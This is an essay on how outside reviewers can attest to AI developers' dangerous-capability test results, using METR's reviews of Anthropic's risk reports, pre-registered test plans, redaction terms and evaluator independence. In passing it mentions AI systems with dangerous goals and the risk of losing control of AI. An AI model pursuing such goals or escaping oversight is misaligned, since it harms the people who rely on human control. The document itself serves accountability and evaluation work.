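> Two virologists and a statistician read all 96 questions and the answer key between 3 and 10 March. They judged 81 questions relevant to the threat in the system card and disputed four answers. Removing those four questions would raise the score from 41% to 42%. The developer's job records list 12 runs. The developer excluded two because a server failed, and including their completed answers leaves the rounded score unchanged. The reviewers recalculated the score from the marks and re-marked 60 randomly chosen answers, disagreeing with three marks. They did not run the model or try other prompts, so they cannot confirm that 41% is the model's best performance. The developer paid them a fee agreed in advance. It could remove confidential details from this statement but could not change the conclusions, and removed nothing.

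This is only about 130 words long and reveals nothing about the questions. The sentence on what the reviewers did not do is as useful as the rest, because it keeps readers from assuming that reviewers who checked the arithmetic also checked the elicitation.

Three METR staff members, for example, state the limits of their work in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They explain that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and that their review was "relatively lightweight". A reader who knew only that METR had "reviewed" the section might have imagined a much deeper investigation. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

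### Registering the plan before the test

Developers can also limit selective reporting by registering a plan, which means depositing a dated copy before they run the test. The plan should fix the model version, the items, the number of runs, the token limit, the treatment of refusals, the reasons for excluding a run, the level of concern and which scores the developer will publish.

Suppose a model would correctly answer 55% of all questions of a certain kind, and the level of concern is 50%. On one run of a 96-question test, it has about a 14% chance of scoring below 50%. A developer who tries five such tests, each with different questions, and publishes only the lowest score has a slightly better than even chance of reporting a score below the level of concern. A registered plan would require the developer to name one test in advance or report all five.

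When a plan contains details that are too sensitive to publish, the developer can instead publish its cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing even one letter of the plan would produce a different hash. A reviewer who later sees the plan can compute the hash again and, if the two hashes match, confirm that the developer hasn't altered the plan.

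A hash doesn't prove that a developer wrote only one plan. The developer could register ten and later reveal the one that suited it, so it should deposit the plan with a named evaluator or in a public register that lists every entry. The developer could also run the test privately before writing the plan. The job records would show this, or an outside evaluator could prevent it by withholding the test items until the developer registers its plan.

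A registered plan shouldn't stop a developer from fixing a mistake. If the grading software is faulty, the developer can regrade the answers, provided it reports the change and both the old and new scores.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risk from automated research and development as "very low". The concern is that AI models could speed up technical research so much that they upset the balance of power between countries, or help AI systems with dangerous goals to cause a catastrophe. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which 16 employees judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

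Readers could see a summary of the employees' survey answers but not the questionnaire. METR obtained the questions and reported in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the lowest probability an employee could choose was "<50% chance". If all 16 had chosen it, their estimates could still have been anywhere from zero to just under 50%. The survey's introduction also described it as one of Anthropic's main inputs for ruling the capability in or out, and the table with the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might have encouraged low answers.

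Anthropic had reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Its system card for Opus 4.6 had already disclosed that five of the 16 first gave higher answers, and that Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant. Following up only on worrying answers can bias a result, as can rechecking only unfavourable runs. A registered plan could have required Anthropic to follow up with everyone. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, but it had only summaries of the conversations.

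METR also learned from its correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The accurate result was that, after the follow-up, 15 employees put the probability below 50% and one had given no direct answer. No outsider could have found this error by checking the published figures.

METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because of its own tests of the model and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. The attestation "METR agrees with Anthropic" would therefore have been true but misleading. METR avoided this by rating the reasoning, the information provided and its own agreement separately for each major claim.

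According to the review, the non-public material METR saw included an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring for faster AI research, and answers to more than two dozen questions from an earlier review. METR did not investigate whether automated AI research would come before dangerous automation in biology or cybersecurity, because it lacked the expertise. It also did not assess whether Anthropic was right to keep the evidence private.

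METR started its review on 6 March and shared two final versions with Anthropic on 27 April. One covers Anthropic's report as first issued, and the other takes account of corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. METR published both and recommends the first. This is good practice, because publishing only the second would have hidden an error that the review had uncovered.

Reviewers should check how a developer describes a figure, as well as the figure itself. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of Anthropic's next risk report, from August 2026, said AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private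 version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording matched Anthropic's estimate, but readers could easily have imagined a much lower number.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models covered were low. It also thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

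Anthropic's conclusions on chemical and biological weapons have had less outside scrutiny in its system cards. The reviewers who questioned the token budget for Claude Mythos 5.1 noted that Anthropic had given third parties a similar version of the model to assess other risks, but had disclosed no independent assessment of its finding that the model fell short of CB-2. They wanted an assessor to see all the non-public data behind such decisions, ask follow-up questions and publish its conclusions. They cited SecureBio's report on one of Anthropic's risk reports as an example to follow.

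### Who controls publication

The terms of access determine how much of a reviewer's findings the public sees. For the February report, Anthropic could veto METR's review altogether, although METR could disclose any redactions. METR said then that it wanted to limit the company's control to redactions.

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has a standard on such terms, AEF-1. SecureBio helped write it and has published an account of how it complies. SecureBio keeps control of its methods, analysis and public reports, and states which versions of a model it could test. It discloses whether a developer paid for the work, and never accepts payment that depends on the results. Developers see its reports before publication and can ask it to remove confidential business information, but not unfavourable results. SecureBio states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

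In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff members company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk-assessment teams. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that some safety information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so evaluators should examine it and publish their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but METR has more access and broader rights to publish.

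Under these terms, Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's reports, but it can still require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

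METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much evidence redaction can still remove. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it had described three weeks earlier. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know how much they are taking on trust.

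For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR instead wrote a private report for each participating company, and the public version included non-public information only with the companies' approval. Anthropic's October terms are better for readers because they make information public unless the company has a permitted reason to remove it.

OpenAI has supported outside tests of early model versions since GPT-4. In November 2026, it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. A delay can matter as much as a redaction if the attestation appears after people have started using the model.

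Companies can change or end these voluntary arrangements. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028, but developers release models far more often than once a year, so readers would still need attestations for individual releases.

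### Whether dependence undermines the result

An evaluator can be financially independent of a developer and still depend on it for access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies have provided access and tokens. *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that METR also refuses donations from AI companies and their employees. But METR can't inspect Anthropic's internal records without Anthropic's permission. The past evaluations that METR lists as having "no company involvement" include several evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download.

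An evaluator who fears losing access might soften a criticism or avoid a sensitive question, and disclosing the redactions would not reveal this. Critics quoted in the same report compare the arrangement to financial auditing, which has a history of conflicts of interest, and want stronger government oversight.

METR's record suggests that depending on developers for access hasn't stopped it from criticising them. It publicly rejected the evidence in Anthropic's February report while Anthropic still had a veto, and later questioned whether the company had already crossed its own warning threshold. But METR agreed both times that the overall risk was low. A finding that a developer should delay a profitable release would be a harder test of its independence. Criticism from a dependent evaluator deserves more weight than praise, because the evaluator has little to gain from criticising the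 company that gives it access.

A common fund could reduce evaluators' financial dependence. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that frontier AI companies pool money for independent assessments, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the first contributions. The fund would help pay evaluators, but it wouldn't give them a right to see anything. A legal duty to undergo audits could give them that right, though much would depend on who chose the auditors and what they were allowed to inspect.

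Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk that people lose control of AI, and companies don't make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly confirm. On this view, researchers need to see and debate the evidence before they can agree on standards.

The objection is strong against broad judgements such as "the risk is very low" but weaker against a score on a withheld test, because a reviewer can count the runs, check the answer key and recalculate the percentage with ordinary methods. Deciding whether that percentage shows that a model is safe takes judgement, and developers should publish as much of the evidence for that judgement as they safely can.

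If a second evaluator repeated the checks, readers would also depend less on one organisation's judgement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, emphasises expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. For the checks to be repeatable, a developer has to keep the items, the model version, the answers and the job records after the first review ends.
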